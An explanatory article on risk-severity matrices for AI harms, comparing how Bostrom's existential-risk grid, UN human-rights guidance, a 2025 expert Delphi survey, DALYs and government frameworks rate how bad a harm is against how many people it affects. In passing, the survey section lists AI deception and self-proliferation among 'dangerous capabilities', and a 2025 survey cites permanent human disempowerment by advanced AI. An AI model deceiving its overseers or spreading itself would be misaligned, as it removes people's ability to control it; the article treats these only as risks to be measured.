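# Risk-severity matrices for AI: plotting how bad a harm is against how many people it affects

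## What a matrix of magnitude and breadth is

A risk-severity matrix is a table for sorting possible harms. One axis shows how badly a harm affects each person, and the other shows how many people it affects. Each cell contains a rating such as "low" or "high". Philosophers, human-rights bodies and AI researchers have sorted risks in these two ways, usually to decide which ones deserve attention first.

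A simple grid that plots how bad a harm is against how many people it affects would put the following two hypothetical AI failures in opposite corners. In the first, a medical chatbot gives the wrong dose for a heart drug, and five people die. In the second, a software update makes a voice assistant mishear its users, and twenty million people each lose half a minute repeating themselves.

| | Up to 100 people | 101 to 1 million people | More than 1 million people |
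|---|---|---|---|
| **Death** | Wrong drug dose (5 people) | | |
| **Serious injury or loss** | | | |
| **Annoyance** | | | Misheard commands (20 million people) |

The drug error is far worse for each victim, but the mishearing affects far more people, so neither ranks higher on both axes. The layout alone doesn't determine which is worse overall. Somebody has to decide how to rate the top left and bottom right corners, and much of the disagreement about such matrices is about that decision.

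### Basic terms

*Magnitude* is how bad a harm is for each person who suffers it. *Breadth* is how many people, or what share of a group, the harm affects. *Severity* is the overall seriousness of a harm if it occurs. It combines magnitude, breadth and often *reversibility*, which is how far anyone can restore the victims to their earlier position. Death is irreversible, for example, whereas a bank can refund a wrongly charged fee.

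*Likelihood* is the probability that a harm occurs within a stated period. The period matters because a 1 per cent chance each year adds up to nearly 10 per cent over a decade. Severity does not depend on likelihood, so a failure that would kill five people is equally severe whether its chance is one in ten or one in a million.

A *band* is a range of values that all get the same score. "101 to 1 million people" is a band, so a harm to 200 people gets the same score on that axis as a harm to 900,000. A *cell* is the box where a band on one axis meets a band on the other.

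The rows of the grid above form an *ordinal scale*, which gives the order of its levels but not the distance between them. Death ranks above injury, and injury above annoyance, but numbering the rows 1, 2 and 3 doesn't make a death three times as bad as an annoyance. Breadth starts as a count of people, and ten people are twice as many as five. But once an assessor sorts the counts into bands and numbers the bands, those numbers also give only the order.

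### The commoner matrix: likelihood against consequence

The risk matrix most people have seen at work plots likelihood against consequence, rather than magnitude against breadth. In *Safety Risk Matrices*, part of its guidance on military equipment, the UK Ministry of Defence uses these axes and typically divides each into three to eight bands, defined by words ("remote", "catastrophic") or numbers. One sample likelihood band runs from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 10,000 per year at a single site. A sample consequence band runs from 1 to 10 "fatalities and weighted injuries", a unit that combines deaths and injuries but gives injuries less weight.

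The severity unit already includes breadth, the number of people affected, so five deaths and a large enough number of broken wrists fall in the same band. A manager who sees only the finished matrix cannot tell which of the two an entry represents.

The ministry acknowledges other limits of the tool. Where both axes carry numbers, neighbouring bands usually differ tenfold, so the risk can vary by a factor of 100 within one cell. Analysts can also use "accident splitting", defining one safety issue as several accidents so that each looks less risky. The same can be done on a grid with a breadth axis. If an analyst divides the voice assistant's twenty million users by country or by device, each entry looks narrower.

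National emergency planners use the same layout. The likelihood axis in the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) has five bands, from under 0.2 per cent to over 25 per cent. These are the chances of a risk occurring within two years if it is malicious, such as a cyber attack, or within five years otherwise. The impact axis goes from 1 ("minor") to 5 ("catastrophic") and covers seven dimensions of harm, including human welfare, essential services and international order. A pandemic from an unknown pathogen is rated catastrophic, with a likelihood of 5 to 25 per cent.

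Assessors do consider breadth when working out such scores. In an earlier edition, the Cabinet Office's *Risk assessment methodology* had them score each dimension from 0 to 5 on the "scope, scale and duration" of the harm, then combine the results into one overall number. Press coverage of past registers gives the headcounts. A "moderate" cyber attack meant up to 200 deaths and up to 400 casualties, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Government Updates UK's National Risk Register with Cyber Warnings*, and a "catastrophic" one meant more than 1,000 deaths, according to ITPro's *Threat of cyber attacks to national security*. Officials therefore considered both how bad the harm was and how many people it affected, but the published matrix doesn't show the two separately.

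A matrix of likelihood and consequence suits a planner choosing between flood defences and backup generators, who needs to know how likely each disaster is and can sensibly plan around total damage. A matrix of magnitude and breadth splits consequence into its two main components, how bad the harm is and how many people it affects, and plots one against the other. It leaves out likelihood unless someone adds a third dimension.

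### Bostrom's grid of scope and severity

The best-known grid of this kind comes from work on human extinction. *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) describes a risk by its scope (the size of the group at risk), its intensity (how badly each individual in the group would fare) and its probability. It combines three levels of scope (personal, local and global) with two of intensity (endurable and terminal) to give six categories. Terminal harms destroy their targets or cripple them irreversibly. For one person, that could mean death, severe permanent brain injury or a life sentence in prison. Genocide is a local terminal harm. Moderate global warming and worldwide recessions are global but endurable, since humanity can recover or find ways to cope.

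A difficulty with any such grid is that the same event can belong in two cells, depending on whose fate the assessor is rating. In one of Bostrom's examples, a Nazi-style empire lasting a decade would be a global endurable risk, because humanity could eventually recover, but it could be a local terminal risk for the people it persecuted. Similarly, if a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose and five people die, the harm is terminal for them but very small when averaged over all its users.

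In 2013 Bostrom, in *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*, enlarged the grid to five levels of scope and three of what this version calls "severity", which is magnitude under another name. The levels of magnitude are:

- imperceptible: barely noticeable
- endurable: significant harm that does not completely ruin quality of life
- crushing: death, or a permanent and drastic reduction in quality of life

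In order of increasing scope, a personal harm affects one individual, a local harm affects a region or a distinct group, and a global harm affects all of humanity or a large part of it. A trans-generational harm affects many generations, and a pan-generational harm affects all or almost all future generations.

The examples for a single person range in severity from the loss of one hair, through a stolen car, to a fatal crash. At the local level, they are the congestion caused by one extra vehicle, a recession in one country, and genocide. Examples at a wider scope include global warming of a hundredth of a degree, which nobody would notice, and the thinning of the ozone layer. Bostrom also left room to extend the scope axis to "cosmic", for a disaster that destroys the potential for intelligent life across the reachable universe, and the severity axis to "hellish", for conditions worse than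 death.

Ageing shows why the scope axis includes generations. It kills everyone, so it seems both global and terminal, but humankind as a whole does not grow old and die. *A New Typology of Risks*, from the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), traces the wider scope axis to this distinction between a lineage and its members. Bostrom draws on a thought experiment by the philosopher Derek Parfit that relies on the same distinction. It compares peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 per cent of humanity, and one that kills everyone. Parfit supposed that most people see the biggest step between peace and the 99 per cent war. He thought the step from 99 to 100 per cent was much bigger, because only total extinction also removes all the generations that would have followed. A scope axis that stopped at "global" would put both wars in the same cell.

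Bostrom built the grid to single out *existential risks*, which threaten to cause the extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life or to ruin its potential permanently and drastically. These risks occupy the corner marked X, where scope and magnitude are both at their top levels, pan-generational and crushing.

With probability held constant, risks get more serious towards the corner of greatest severity and breadth. The grid doesn't show how much more serious, so Bostrom uses arithmetic. If Earth stays habitable for another billion years and can sustain a billion people at a time, the future could hold at least 10¹⁶ human lives of normal length. Cutting the chance of losing that future by a millionth of one percentage point (one part in 10⁸) is then worth at least 100 million lives in expectation. This is a calculation of *expected harm*, which is the amount of harm multiplied by its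 probability, summed over the possible outcomes.

Bostrom states the assumptions behind the calculation: lives usually have positive value, two similar lives are worth twice as much as one, and it makes no difference when a life takes place. The second is a form of *aggregation*, which means adding up harms to different people so that many small harms can outweigh one large one. A reader who rejects this assumption can still use the grid to sort risks, but loses the argument that risks in the marked corner are so much worse than the others.

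### A 2025 survey of AI risks

*The AI Risk Spectrum* (Grey and Segerie, 2025), a textbook chapter from the French Center for AI Safety, reprints Bostrom's grid with the same bands, then sorts AI risks into its own levels.

The lowest level covers individual and local risks, such as a self-driving car crash, a hiring algorithm that disadvantages an applicant, or an AI failure that disrupts a city's traffic. Grey and Segerie estimate that harms at this level already affect thousands to hundreds of thousands of people. A risk is catastrophic if it affects close to 10 per cent of the world's population, roughly 800 million people today, across a wide geographic area, but humanity can eventually recover. Their AI examples include mass unemployment that destabilises economies and surveillance that lets authoritarian rulers control hundreds of millions of people. Existential risks are those from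 which humanity could never recover, such as its permanent disempowerment by advanced AI.

The 10 per cent threshold puts a number on a boundary that Bostrom's bands describe only in words, but it measures only breadth. Grey and Segerie's examples make clear that they have grave harms in mind, although a nuisance to a billion people would also meet the threshold. "Affected" also can't mean "killed", because they list the 1918 influenza among historical catastrophes, and its 50 to 100 million deaths were well under a tenth of the people then alive.

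Their levels also leave a gap lower down. A harm to fifty million people affects too many for the bottom level as they describe it but too few to reach the 10 per cent line, although they also write of catastrophic risks affecting "millions to billions". A bigger problem is that the levels form a single scale on which magnitude and breadth mostly rise together. The five drug deaths fit the bottom level, but the twenty million misheard users have no obvious place on the scale, and a two-axis grid is useful for such cases.

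### Scale, scope and irremediability in human-rights work

Human-rights practitioners developed similar axes for a different purpose, which was to tell companies what to fix first. The UN Human Rights Council endorsed the *Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights* in June 2011. They are not a binding treaty, but they set out what companies should do about harm to people's rights. Their commentary states that the severity of impacts "will be judged by their scale, scope and irremediable character".

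The United Nations' interpretive guide, *The Corporate Responsibility to Respect Human Rights* (2012), defines scale, scope and irremediability. Scale is the gravity of the impact. Scope is the number of people it affects or will affect, including those whom environmental damage reaches later. Irremediability means any limit on the ability to restore victims to a situation at least equivalent to their situation before the impact. Money counts only to the extent that it can bring about that restoration. A payment to the families of the five dead patients would therefore not make the harm any less irremediable.

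An impact needs only one of these characteristics to count as severe under the UN approach, whereas Bostrom's marked corner requires the extreme on both axes. Five deaths are severe because of their gravity alone, and a moderate harm can become severe if it affects enough people. The approach still requires a minimum magnitude, however many people are affected, because the UN is concerned with actions that remove or reduce a person's ability to enjoy human rights. The misheard commands don't qualify, since half a minute of irritation does neither.

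The UN also treats reversibility as a separate factor, whereas Bostrom includes permanence in his definition of "crushing" and, by counting effects across generations, in scope. Treating it separately lets the UN account for harms that become harder to repair the longer a company delays. If a firm unfairly dismisses workers and takes too long to put things right, they may have to move away for other jobs, which makes reinstatement difficult. Companies that can't address every impact at once should therefore start with the most severe ones and those that would become impossible to remedy if they waited.

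Two further points limit how far anyone can turn this into a fixed table. First, severity in the Guiding Principles is relative to the other impacts a company has found, so there is no fixed list of scores, and an impact that ranks first at one firm might rank fifth at another. Second, low probability alone does not justify giving a severe impact lower priority. The United Nations contrasts this with traditional risk assessment, which weighs probability alongside consequences, whereas severity must be the dominant factor for risks to human rights.

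### The trouble with the word "scale"

The word "scale" is used inconsistently, and "severity" almost as much so. In human-rights documents "scale" means magnitude, so a harm of great scale may have a single victim, whereas in ordinary English a large-scale harm has many. The United Nations uses the everyday sense in its own guide, where gross human-rights violations may include those "taking place on a large scale".

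| Source | Word for magnitude | Word for breadth |
|---|---|---|
| Bostrom, 2002 | intensity | scope |
| Bostrom, 2013 | severity | scope |
| United Nations | scale, or gravity | scope |
| UK Ministry of Defence | severity, which includes headcount | no separate word |

The same confusion arises in AI policy, where both usages appear. The Council of Europe's HUDERIA guidance, a method for assessing how AI systems affect human rights, follows the human-rights usage, while some AI companies include a number of deaths in their definitions of "severe harm". An engineer who reads "scale: high" on a human-rights assessment might think of millions of users, when the rating could describe a serious harm to one person.

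## Measuring how bad a harm is

To rate harms consistently, assessors usually compare each one with an *anchor*, a short description or figure written for each severity level. "Death", "serious injury or loss" and "annoyance" are rough anchors. The middle one would cover both a chatbot that persuades a user to hand over their savings and a chatbot whose advice leads a user to lose an eye. More detailed anchors can separate such cases, but whoever writes them has to decide which harms belong at the same level.

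In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts to rate 24 AI risks using a rubric with five levels and ten kinds of harm. The researchers adapted the rubric from two earlier projects, neither of which had tried to compare different kinds of harm on one scale.

### Where the anchors came from

The ten kinds of harm come from the AI Harm Framework, developed by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research group at Georgetown University. *Adding Structure to AI Harm* (Hoffmann and Frase, 2023) presented the framework after CSET had spent a year annotating about 100 cases from the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports on harmful AI behaviour. The framework separates tangible harms, which an outsider can observe and verify, from intangible harms, which nobody can observe directly. The tangible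 group covers physical health, money, property, infrastructure and the environment. The intangible group covers harmful content, differential treatment, human and civil rights, democratic norms and privacy.

The annotators agreed most about deaths and disagreed more often about intangible harms. In 2020, an AI-powered camera at a Scottish football club kept mistaking a referee's bald head for the ball and missed the action. Hoffmann and Frase note that some people might call this a disappointment, while others might argue that the fans or the referee suffered emotional distress, and therefore harm.

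Hoffmann and Frase's framework sorts harms by type and has no levels of severity, so a scraped knee and a death can both go under physical health. They planned to add "severity" and "spread" later as separate dimensions, which are close to magnitude and breadth.

In *Scalable AI Incident Classification*, Simon Mylius (2025), then a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, describes a tool that uses a language model to score incidents in the same database on a five-level scale for each of the ten kinds of harm, using countable criteria where possible. The model first summarises the reports and lists the harms. A second request then rates each harm from that list alone, because commentary in the original reports had caused errors. Spot checks suggested that about 20 per cent of incidents might have a rating one or two points away from a human's, and two points is the difference between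 "minor" and "severe".

Mylius also warned that levels are not equivalent across categories. A 4 for privacy and a 4 for physical harm are both high within their categories, but they are not necessarily equally bad.

### Headcount inside "severity"

The anchors used in the expert survey combined the two dimensions that CSET had planned to keep separate. Four of the ten columns, slightly shortened, show how.

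| Level | Physical harm | Financial loss | Privacy | Democratic norms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **1 Negligible** | None, or minor injuries | Under $10,000 | None, or a contained breach of basic data | None, or minor violations |
| **2 Minor** | Moderate to severe injuries, no deaths | $10,000 to $1 million | Identifiable data on up to 1,000 people | Election interference and widespread misinformation |
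| **3 Substantial** | 1 to 99 casualties | $1 million to $100 million | Identifiable data on up to 1 million people | Systematic voter suppression |
| **4 Severe** | Mass casualties, up to 1 million | $100 million to $10 billion | Breach affecting over 1 million people, up to a society-wide collapse of privacy | Authoritarian takeover |
| **5 Catastrophic** | Over 1 million deaths, or a threat to humanity's existence | $100 billion to over $10 trillion | Total surveillance state | Global democratic collapse or authoritarian lock-in |

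The physical column measures magnitude at first and breadth further down. Injuries get worse between "negligible" and "minor", but from "substantial" onwards the levels are defined by the number of casualties, so the harm to each victim can stay the same. An AI error that blinded 10,000 people and killed nobody would be "minor", one level below a single death, if "casualties" means only deaths, but "severe" if it includes the injured.

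A rubric whose magnitude score rises with the number of victims is a poor fit for a matrix that also has a breadth axis, because an assessor would count the victims twice. Going from 50 deaths to 5,000 would raise both scores, although each victim's fate was the same. The magnitude axis needs anchors that describe what happens to one person, such as a bruise, a lost limb or a death.

The bands also vary in width, which the table below gives in orders of magnitude (factors of ten). The table counts casualties as deaths and starts the "severe" band at 100, where the next lower band ends.

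| Level | Deaths | Orders of magnitude | Financial loss | Orders of magnitude |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Minor** | None | n/a | $10,000 to $1 million | 2 |
| **Substantial** | 1 to 99 | about 2 | $1 million to $100 million | 2 |
| **Severe** | 100 to 1 million | 4 | $100 million to $10 billion | 2 |
| *(no level)* | | | $10 billion to $100 billion | 1 |
| **Catastrophic** | 1 million to everyone alive, about 8 billion | almost 4 | $100 billion to $10 trillion | 2, with no upper limit |

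An AI failure that killed 100 people would get the same rating as one that killed 900,000. The financial bands are narrower and more regular, but they have a gap between "severe" and "catastrophic" that leaves out losses between $10 billion and $100 billion. The bands for property damage leave out the same range.

Saeri and colleagues acknowledge the gap. The top level originally began at $10 billion, but people who tested the survey found that too low, and some risks already cause more damage than that each year. The researchers raised the threshold to $100 billion and decided against a sixth level, which would have made the task harder for little extra precision. At least one expert used a figure that falls in the gap, doubting that pragmatic measures could keep the cost of AI discrimination below $20 billion a year. No level covers $20 billion, but over the survey's five-year period that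 annual cost adds up to $100 billion, the threshold for "catastrophic".

### Comparing the columns

Each row of the rubric puts deaths, money and lost rights at the same level, which implies a rough exchange rate between them. The minimum thresholds for "substantial" (one death or $1 million) and "severe" (100 deaths or $100 million) both imply $1 million per death. The minimum for "catastrophic" is a million deaths or $100 billion, which implies $100,000 per death. The original $10 billion threshold would have implied $10,000 per death.

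Mylius had ruled out comparing different types of harm, but the survey required it. According to MIT FutureTech, the research group that ran the survey with the University of Queensland, experts had to use the highest applicable level if a risk could cause several types of harm. A breach exposing two million people's data is rated "severe", a higher level than the "substantial" rating for fifty deaths.

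The choice of column can affect the rating as much as the harm itself. When the voice assistant mishears people and wastes half a minute for each of twenty million users, the harm is rated "negligible" because the rubric counts only direct financial loss. But those users lose about 167,000 hours in total, worth $3.3 million at $20 an hour. Hoffmann and Frase note that treating a delay as a financial harm can be appropriate in some contexts. An assessor who did so here would rate the mishearing "substantial", the same level as the five deaths from the wrong drug dose.

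### What the experts estimated

The survey used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read a summary of the group's answers and reasons, and can then revise their own answers. It ran for three rounds, from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 experts completed all three. For each risk they knew about, the experts divided 100 points among the five levels to show how likely they thought each level of harm was over the next five years.

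They did this for two scenarios. In "business as usual", organisations and governments add no further safeguards specifically for AI. In "pragmatic mitigations", they make cost-effective efforts to reduce the risks. The table shows the panel's average answers for the five risks with the highest expected severity.

| Risk | Mean severity, 1 to 5, business as usual | Chance of catastrophic harm, business as usual | Chance of catastrophic harm, pragmatic mitigations |
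|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 12% |
| Competitive dynamics | 3.49 | 16.6% | 7% |
| Power centralisation | 3.47 | 18.0% | 11% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | between 5% and 10% |

Under business as usual, 18 of the 24 risks had more than a 10 per cent chance of causing catastrophic harm. With pragmatic mitigations, all 24 still had more than a 5 per cent chance, but only five remained above 10 per cent: dangerous capabilities, weapons and cyberattacks, power centralisation, environmental harm, and inequality and unemployment. "Dangerous capabilities" means abilities such as deception, weapons design or self-proliferation, which could cause mass harm through misuse, through an AI system pursuing the wrong goals, or by accident.

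A risk can reach the top level through any of the ten columns, including financial loss alone, so a 21.5 per cent chance of catastrophic harm is not the same as a 21.5 per cent chance of a million deaths. The researchers warned against combining the percentages into one overall figure because the categories overlap and the scenarios behind them may interact, according to GlobeNewswire's *International AI experts warn of potentially catastrophic risks from AI* (2026).

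### How far to trust the percentages

Saeri and colleagues describe the percentages as averages of subjective beliefs, which nobody has calibrated against real-world frequencies. Their panelists were AI risk specialists, not forecasters with a record of accurate predictions. Domain experts often give extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than skilled forecasters do, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than their colleagues. Earlier forecasting tournaments produced far lower estimates, between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030. But in at least one of them, an event had to kill about 800 million people to count as a catastrophe, so the figures aren't directly comparable.

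For dangerous capabilities, the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 16.9 to 26.4 per cent. This shows roughly how much the average might have moved with a different sample of similar experts, but it doesn't correct for a bias that most of them share. The average also doesn't show how sharply the experts disagreed about the probability of the worst outcomes. Some panels were much smaller than others. Only 34 experts rated environmental harm, one of the five risks that stayed above 10 per cent with mitigations, whereas 120 listed dangerous capabilities among their areas of expertise.

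The anchors are another source of error. Saeri and colleagues suggest that authoritarian lock-in might be closer in severity to 100 million deaths than to the one million at which the top level starts. Experts may also have focused on whichever column was easiest to picture, such as money. Small changes to the anchors could push individual risks across the 10 per cent line, so the line is safer to use for comparing risks than as a finding about each one.

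One participant asked the more basic question of what to compare the harm with. Some formulas overestimate kidney function in certain groups of patients, who then miss out on transplants, and some die waiting. The alternative might be an expensive blood test that the same patients' insurance doesn't cover. If so, how many of the deaths should count against the formula? The anchors give a number of casualties but no baseline, so two experts could agree on every fact and still choose different levels.

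### Harms without a column

The ten columns don't include psychological harm, which may help explain why "overreliance and unsafe use", which includes emotional dependence on AI, ranked higher as a worry than it did by severity. It came eighth of the 24 risks when all the experts chose the three that worried them most, but twentieth by rated severity. Saeri and colleagues suggest that experts may have been weighing concerns that the rubric doesn't fully capture, although people may also give more weight to prominent risks outside their own field.

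Gomez, Harré and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing AI incident escalation*, found a similar problem when they tested rules for deciding which AI incidents need an international response. Two of their ten test cases were psychological harm from chatbots and the mass production of sexualised deepfakes with xAI's chatbot Grok, at a rate that reached about 6,700 images an hour. Both cases scored 3 in several categories but didn't reach 4 in any, and the scale had no way to combine several 3s into a higher rating. Distress, emotional dependence and loss of dignity didn't match any of the scale's anchors. Elsewhere in the paper, the deepfakes reach 4 or 5 when assessors treat millions of images as a single case, so the rating also depends on what counts as one incident.

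The incident scale has changed since Mylius's first version. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker* now has 13 categories, including psychological harm, epistemic harm, and child sexual exploitation and abuse. It still rates one incident at a time, so it misses harms that build up across many events, such as job losses.

A risk can look mild because the rubric has no column for the harm it involves. The survey included the welfare of AI systems, but its rubric covered only harms to people, their institutions and their surroundings. Experts had to adapt the column for human and civil rights to rate this risk, and several said that their ratings reflected confusion about the question. Saeri and colleagues therefore left the risk out of their charts and warned readers not to conclude from its low scores that it is unimportant.

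### What an average of ordinal ratings assumes

The researchers calculated a mean severity of 3.49 by multiplying each level's number by its probability and adding up the results. This treats the levels as evenly spaced, although their anchors are far from it. Going from "negligible" to "minor" counts as the same increase in harm as going from "severe" to "catastrophic", but the first step separates minor injuries from more serious ones, and the second takes the death toll past a million.

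Suppose that one risk is certain to cause "substantial" harm, while another has a 50% chance of causing "negligible" harm and a 50% chance of causing "catastrophic" harm. Both have a mean severity score of 3. Going by the physical column, the first would kill at most 99 people, while the second would kill at least 500,000 on average, more than 5,000 times as many.

The survey's results show a smaller version of this. Dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics have the same mean, 3.49, but dangerous capabilities have a higher chance of catastrophe, by about five percentage points. The reported benefit of mitigations is hard to interpret for the same reason. Mitigations lowered mean severity by a median of 0.44 points across the 24 risks. That drop could come from moving 44 percentage points of probability from "severe" to "substantial", or from moving 11 percentage points from "catastrophic"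 to "negligible", and the second change could prevent far more deaths.

The chance of reaching a given severity level is a safer measure because it uses only the order of the levels, without assuming anything about the distances between them. The survey's percentages for catastrophic harm are measures of this kind, so they are more informative than the means. *Measuring AI harms with multidimensional Lorenz Zonoids* (2026), a statistical analysis of about 1,500 incidents from the MIT tracker, also treats severity scores as ordinal.

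### The Australian government's consequence table

The *Appendix: Risk consequence guidance table* in Australian government guidance on AI has five levels, from "insignificant" to "severe", for each of eight kinds of risk, including discrimination, breaches of privacy and loss of access to public services. It uses phrases such as "a modest number of users" and "broad segments of the public" rather than figures.

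None of these anchors mentions a death, and they mix magnitude and breadth even more closely than the Delphi rubric does. Discrimination is "minor" if it is limited and affects a small number of people, and "severe" if it does severe harm across much of the population. Suppose an AI system wrongly cuts off one disabled person's income for a year. The number of people affected fits "minor", but the harm to that person is closer to "severe". The guidance calls its examples illustrative, so assessors have to choose between the two ratings and could reasonably disagree.

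The wording also brings in reversibility and public reaction. Problems at the lower levels tend to be short-lived or quickly fixed, while the top level for access to services refers to "irreversible" damage. The top level for discrimination includes "public outrage", and one sign of severe reputational damage is a minister losing confidence in the agency. An agency may well want to track its reputation, but public anger is a poor guide to how badly people have suffered. Harm to a group that attracts little attention could be rated lower than equally serious harm to a group whose case makes the news.

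### Disability-adjusted life years

Instead of written levels, health researchers often use a *cardinal scale* to compare very different harms, such as malaria and road accidents. The numbers on a cardinal scale measure amounts, so twenty units are twice as bad as ten. The unit is the disability-adjusted life year (DALY), equal to one lost year of healthy life. Researchers developed it in the early 1990s for the World Bank and the World Health Organization, and the Global Burden of Disease study, an international effort to measure the world's ill health, still uses it.

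The calculation adds the years that people lose by dying early to the healthy time that they lose while ill or injured:

**DALYs = (N × L) + (I × W × D)**

- N is the number of deaths.
- L is the average number of years that the people who died could still have expected to live, according to a standard life table.
- I is the number of new cases of illness or injury.
- W is the disability weight, from 0 for full health to 1 for a state as bad as death.
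- D is the average length of a case, in years.

The weights come largely from surveys in which people read descriptions of two patients and choose the healthier one. On the Global Burden of Disease scale, a moderate episode of depression has a weight of about 0.4 and blindness about 0.19. Recent editions of the study replace the second half of the formula with the weight of a condition multiplied by the number of people living with it in a given year. The version above suits a single AI failure better because it includes the harm victims suffer in later years.

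Suppose the five patients who received the wrong drug dose could each have expected another 20 years of life. Their deaths account for 5 × 20 = 100 DALYs. If a chatbot's bad advice gave 200 people moderate depression for a year, the total would be 200 × 0.4 × 1 = 80 DALYs. Dividing each total by the number of victims gives 20 DALYs per death and 0.4 per case of depression. These per-person figures measure only magnitude. Multiplying them by the number of victims adds breadth. Calculating DALYs doesn't settle the ethical question of whether enough cases of depression could outweigh a death.

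The DALY also involves value judgements. A death at 20 counts for more than a death at 80, which some people find fair and others don't. Disability weights measure lost health, not lost happiness, and many disabled people rate their lives more highly than the weights might suggest. Early versions of the DALY gave extra weight to years lived in young adulthood and less weight to years further in the future. The Global Burden of Disease study dropped both adjustments in its 2010 edition.

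The main limitation of DALYs for AI harms is that they measure only health. Physical harm is the only one of the ten columns in the Delphi rubric that converts directly into DALYs. Damage to infrastructure or the environment counts if it makes people ill or kills them, but a stolen pension, a leaked message or a rigged election has no disability weight. A person who appears in a sexualised deepfake adds to the total only if the experience leads to depression or another recognised disorder, however humiliating it was. The twenty million users who had to repeat themselves add nothing, because irritation isn't a loss of health.

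The calculation only partly covers discrimination. If a biased kidney formula leads to a patient's death, the total includes the years the patient lost, but it would be the same if the error had struck patients at random. Human extinction would count as the remaining healthy years of everyone alive at the time. The future generations Bostrom included in the scope axis would add nothing, since people who are never born have no life expectancy to lose.

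## Counting the people affected

The breadth of a harm depends on whom the assessor counts, even though counting people seems easier than measuring magnitude. Suppose that 40,000 patients asked the medical chatbot about heart drugs, that it gave 50 of them the wrong dose, and that five of those 50 died. The number of people affected could be 40,000, 50 or 5, or more than 40,000 if the assessor includes the patients' families.

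### People exposed and people harmed

Researchers who study asteroid strikes keep these numbers apart. *Population Vulnerability Models for Asteroid Impact Risk Assessment* (2017) defines risk as the expected loss, which is the product of three factors:

**Risk = probability × exposure × vulnerability**

For an asteroid strike, probability is the chance that it happens, exposure is the number of people in the area hit, and vulnerability is the share of those people who would die. If an asteroid has a 1 in 1,000 chance of hitting a city of a million people and would kill 30 per cent of them, the expected loss is 300 lives.

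Multiplying exposure by vulnerability gives the number of people harmed if the event happens. For the chatbot, exposure is 40,000 and vulnerability to death is 1 in 8,000, which gives the five deaths. Exposure is usually easier to find. A company can get the number of users from its own records, but it may need medical follow-up to learn how many of them were harmed.

The number of people exposed to a harm can differ from the number harmed. *On the influence of impact effect modelling for global asteroid impact risk* (2016) describes a simplified analysis that set vulnerability to one, so that an impact killed everyone in the map square it hit. The fuller model lets the blast and other effects weaken with distance, so some people inside the square can survive and some outside it can die. Counting an AI system's users as the people affected has the same faults as the simplified analysis, because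 most users may be unharmed and some victims may not be users.

### Users and third parties

A count of an AI system's users could leave out every victim. An employer uses a hiring algorithm, but the algorithm's mistakes harm the applicants. Someone who appears in a sexualised deepfake may never have opened the app that made it.

Counting everyone whom a system affects "directly or indirectly" solves this problem but has no obvious stopping point. The five deaths also affect the patients' relatives, their doctors, and perhaps other patients who stop trusting medical advice. If an assessor includes all these people in the breadth count and rates the magnitude as "death", the entry counts the bereaved among the dead. Separate entries for each magnitude are safer, such as one for the five people who died and another for the thirty who lost a relative.

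### Present and future people

The count needs a time period, as likelihood does. A recruitment tool that screens 10,000 new applicants a year will have screened 100,000 after a decade. Two assessors could therefore put the same tool in different bands if one counts a single year and the other counts ten.

Some harms also affect people who don't exist yet. Bostrom gave future generations their own levels on the scope axis, but most methods for assessing a single AI system cover them separately, if at all.

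### The Turing Institute's number bands

The Council of Europe, a human-rights organisation of 46 states that is separate from the European Union, asked the Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national centre for data science and AI, to design a way of assessing AI systems. The resulting proposal, *Human Rights, Democracy, and the Rule of Law Assurance Framework for AI* (Leslie, Burr and colleagues, 2021), divided the number of people affected into four bands.

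| People affected | Breadth score | Warning to the project team |
|---|---|---|
| **1 to 10,000** | 0.5 | None |
| **10,001 to 100,000** | 1 | Moderate risk factor |
| **100,001 to 1 million** | 1.5 | Major risk factor |
| **Over 1 million** | 2 | Major risk factor |

The project team counts everyone whom the system would affect, directly or indirectly, if the project "optimally scales". A hospital trying out a chatbot on 200 patients would enter the number of people the chatbot would reach if the project succeeded, which might be millions. This makes sense for an early check meant to decide how much scrutiny a project needs before anyone builds it. It also makes the score depend partly on the developer's ambitions.

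The team answers this question once for the whole system. In the sample report, every potential harm, from confusion about whether a user is dealing with a machine to loss of life, has the same breadth score. The bands therefore measure how many people are exposed to the system rather than how many it harms. A chatbot that would advise 40,000 patients gets a breadth score of 1 for deaths, even if the team expects it to kill only five of them.

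The bands also differ in width. The middle two each cover a factor of ten, but the lowest covers a factor of 10,000, and the highest runs from a million people to everyone alive, a factor of about 8,000.

Leslie and colleagues deliberately gave breadth, the number of people affected, a small role. They score gravity, or magnitude, from 1 to 4 in whole steps, while breadth scores rise in half steps. They describe breadth as a "crucial but supplementary weight" in a risk formula that also includes likelihood.

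Two more questions cover whether the effects stay within organisations or reach local, national or global populations, and how long they could last, with five bands from less than a year to more than 60 years. If a system could affect more than 100,000 people for ten years or more, and the team rates a relevant harm as at least "possible", Leslie and colleagues recommend a full human-rights impact assessment and an oversight board that represents the affected communities.

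### The rare-disease objection

Alessandro Mantelero, a law professor at the Polytechnic University of Turin, objects to using fixed numbers. In *The Fundamental Rights Impact Assessment (FRIA) in the AI Act* (2024), he imagines an AI system in a national health service that discriminates against people with a rare disease. Only 5,000 people have the disease, so the harm falls in the lowest band even though it could affect all of them.

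Mantelero proposes measuring breadth as a percentage of the group that the system could affect. If a government uses AI to award financial aid to families with three or more children, the group is those families, not the whole population. Experts then rate this share, which Mantelero calls exposure, on a scale from "low" to "very high" that they adapt to the case.

This method also counts the number of people affected toward likelihood, whereas the United Nations' approach counts it toward severity. Mantelero combines this exposure with probability to get likelihood, and combines magnitude with the effort needed to reverse the harm to get severity.

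A headcount cannot distinguish a system that fails all 5,000 patients with a particular disease from one that fails 5,000 patients at random, although these are different kinds of fault. The first suggests discrimination, and the patients can't rely on others with the same condition having been treated properly.

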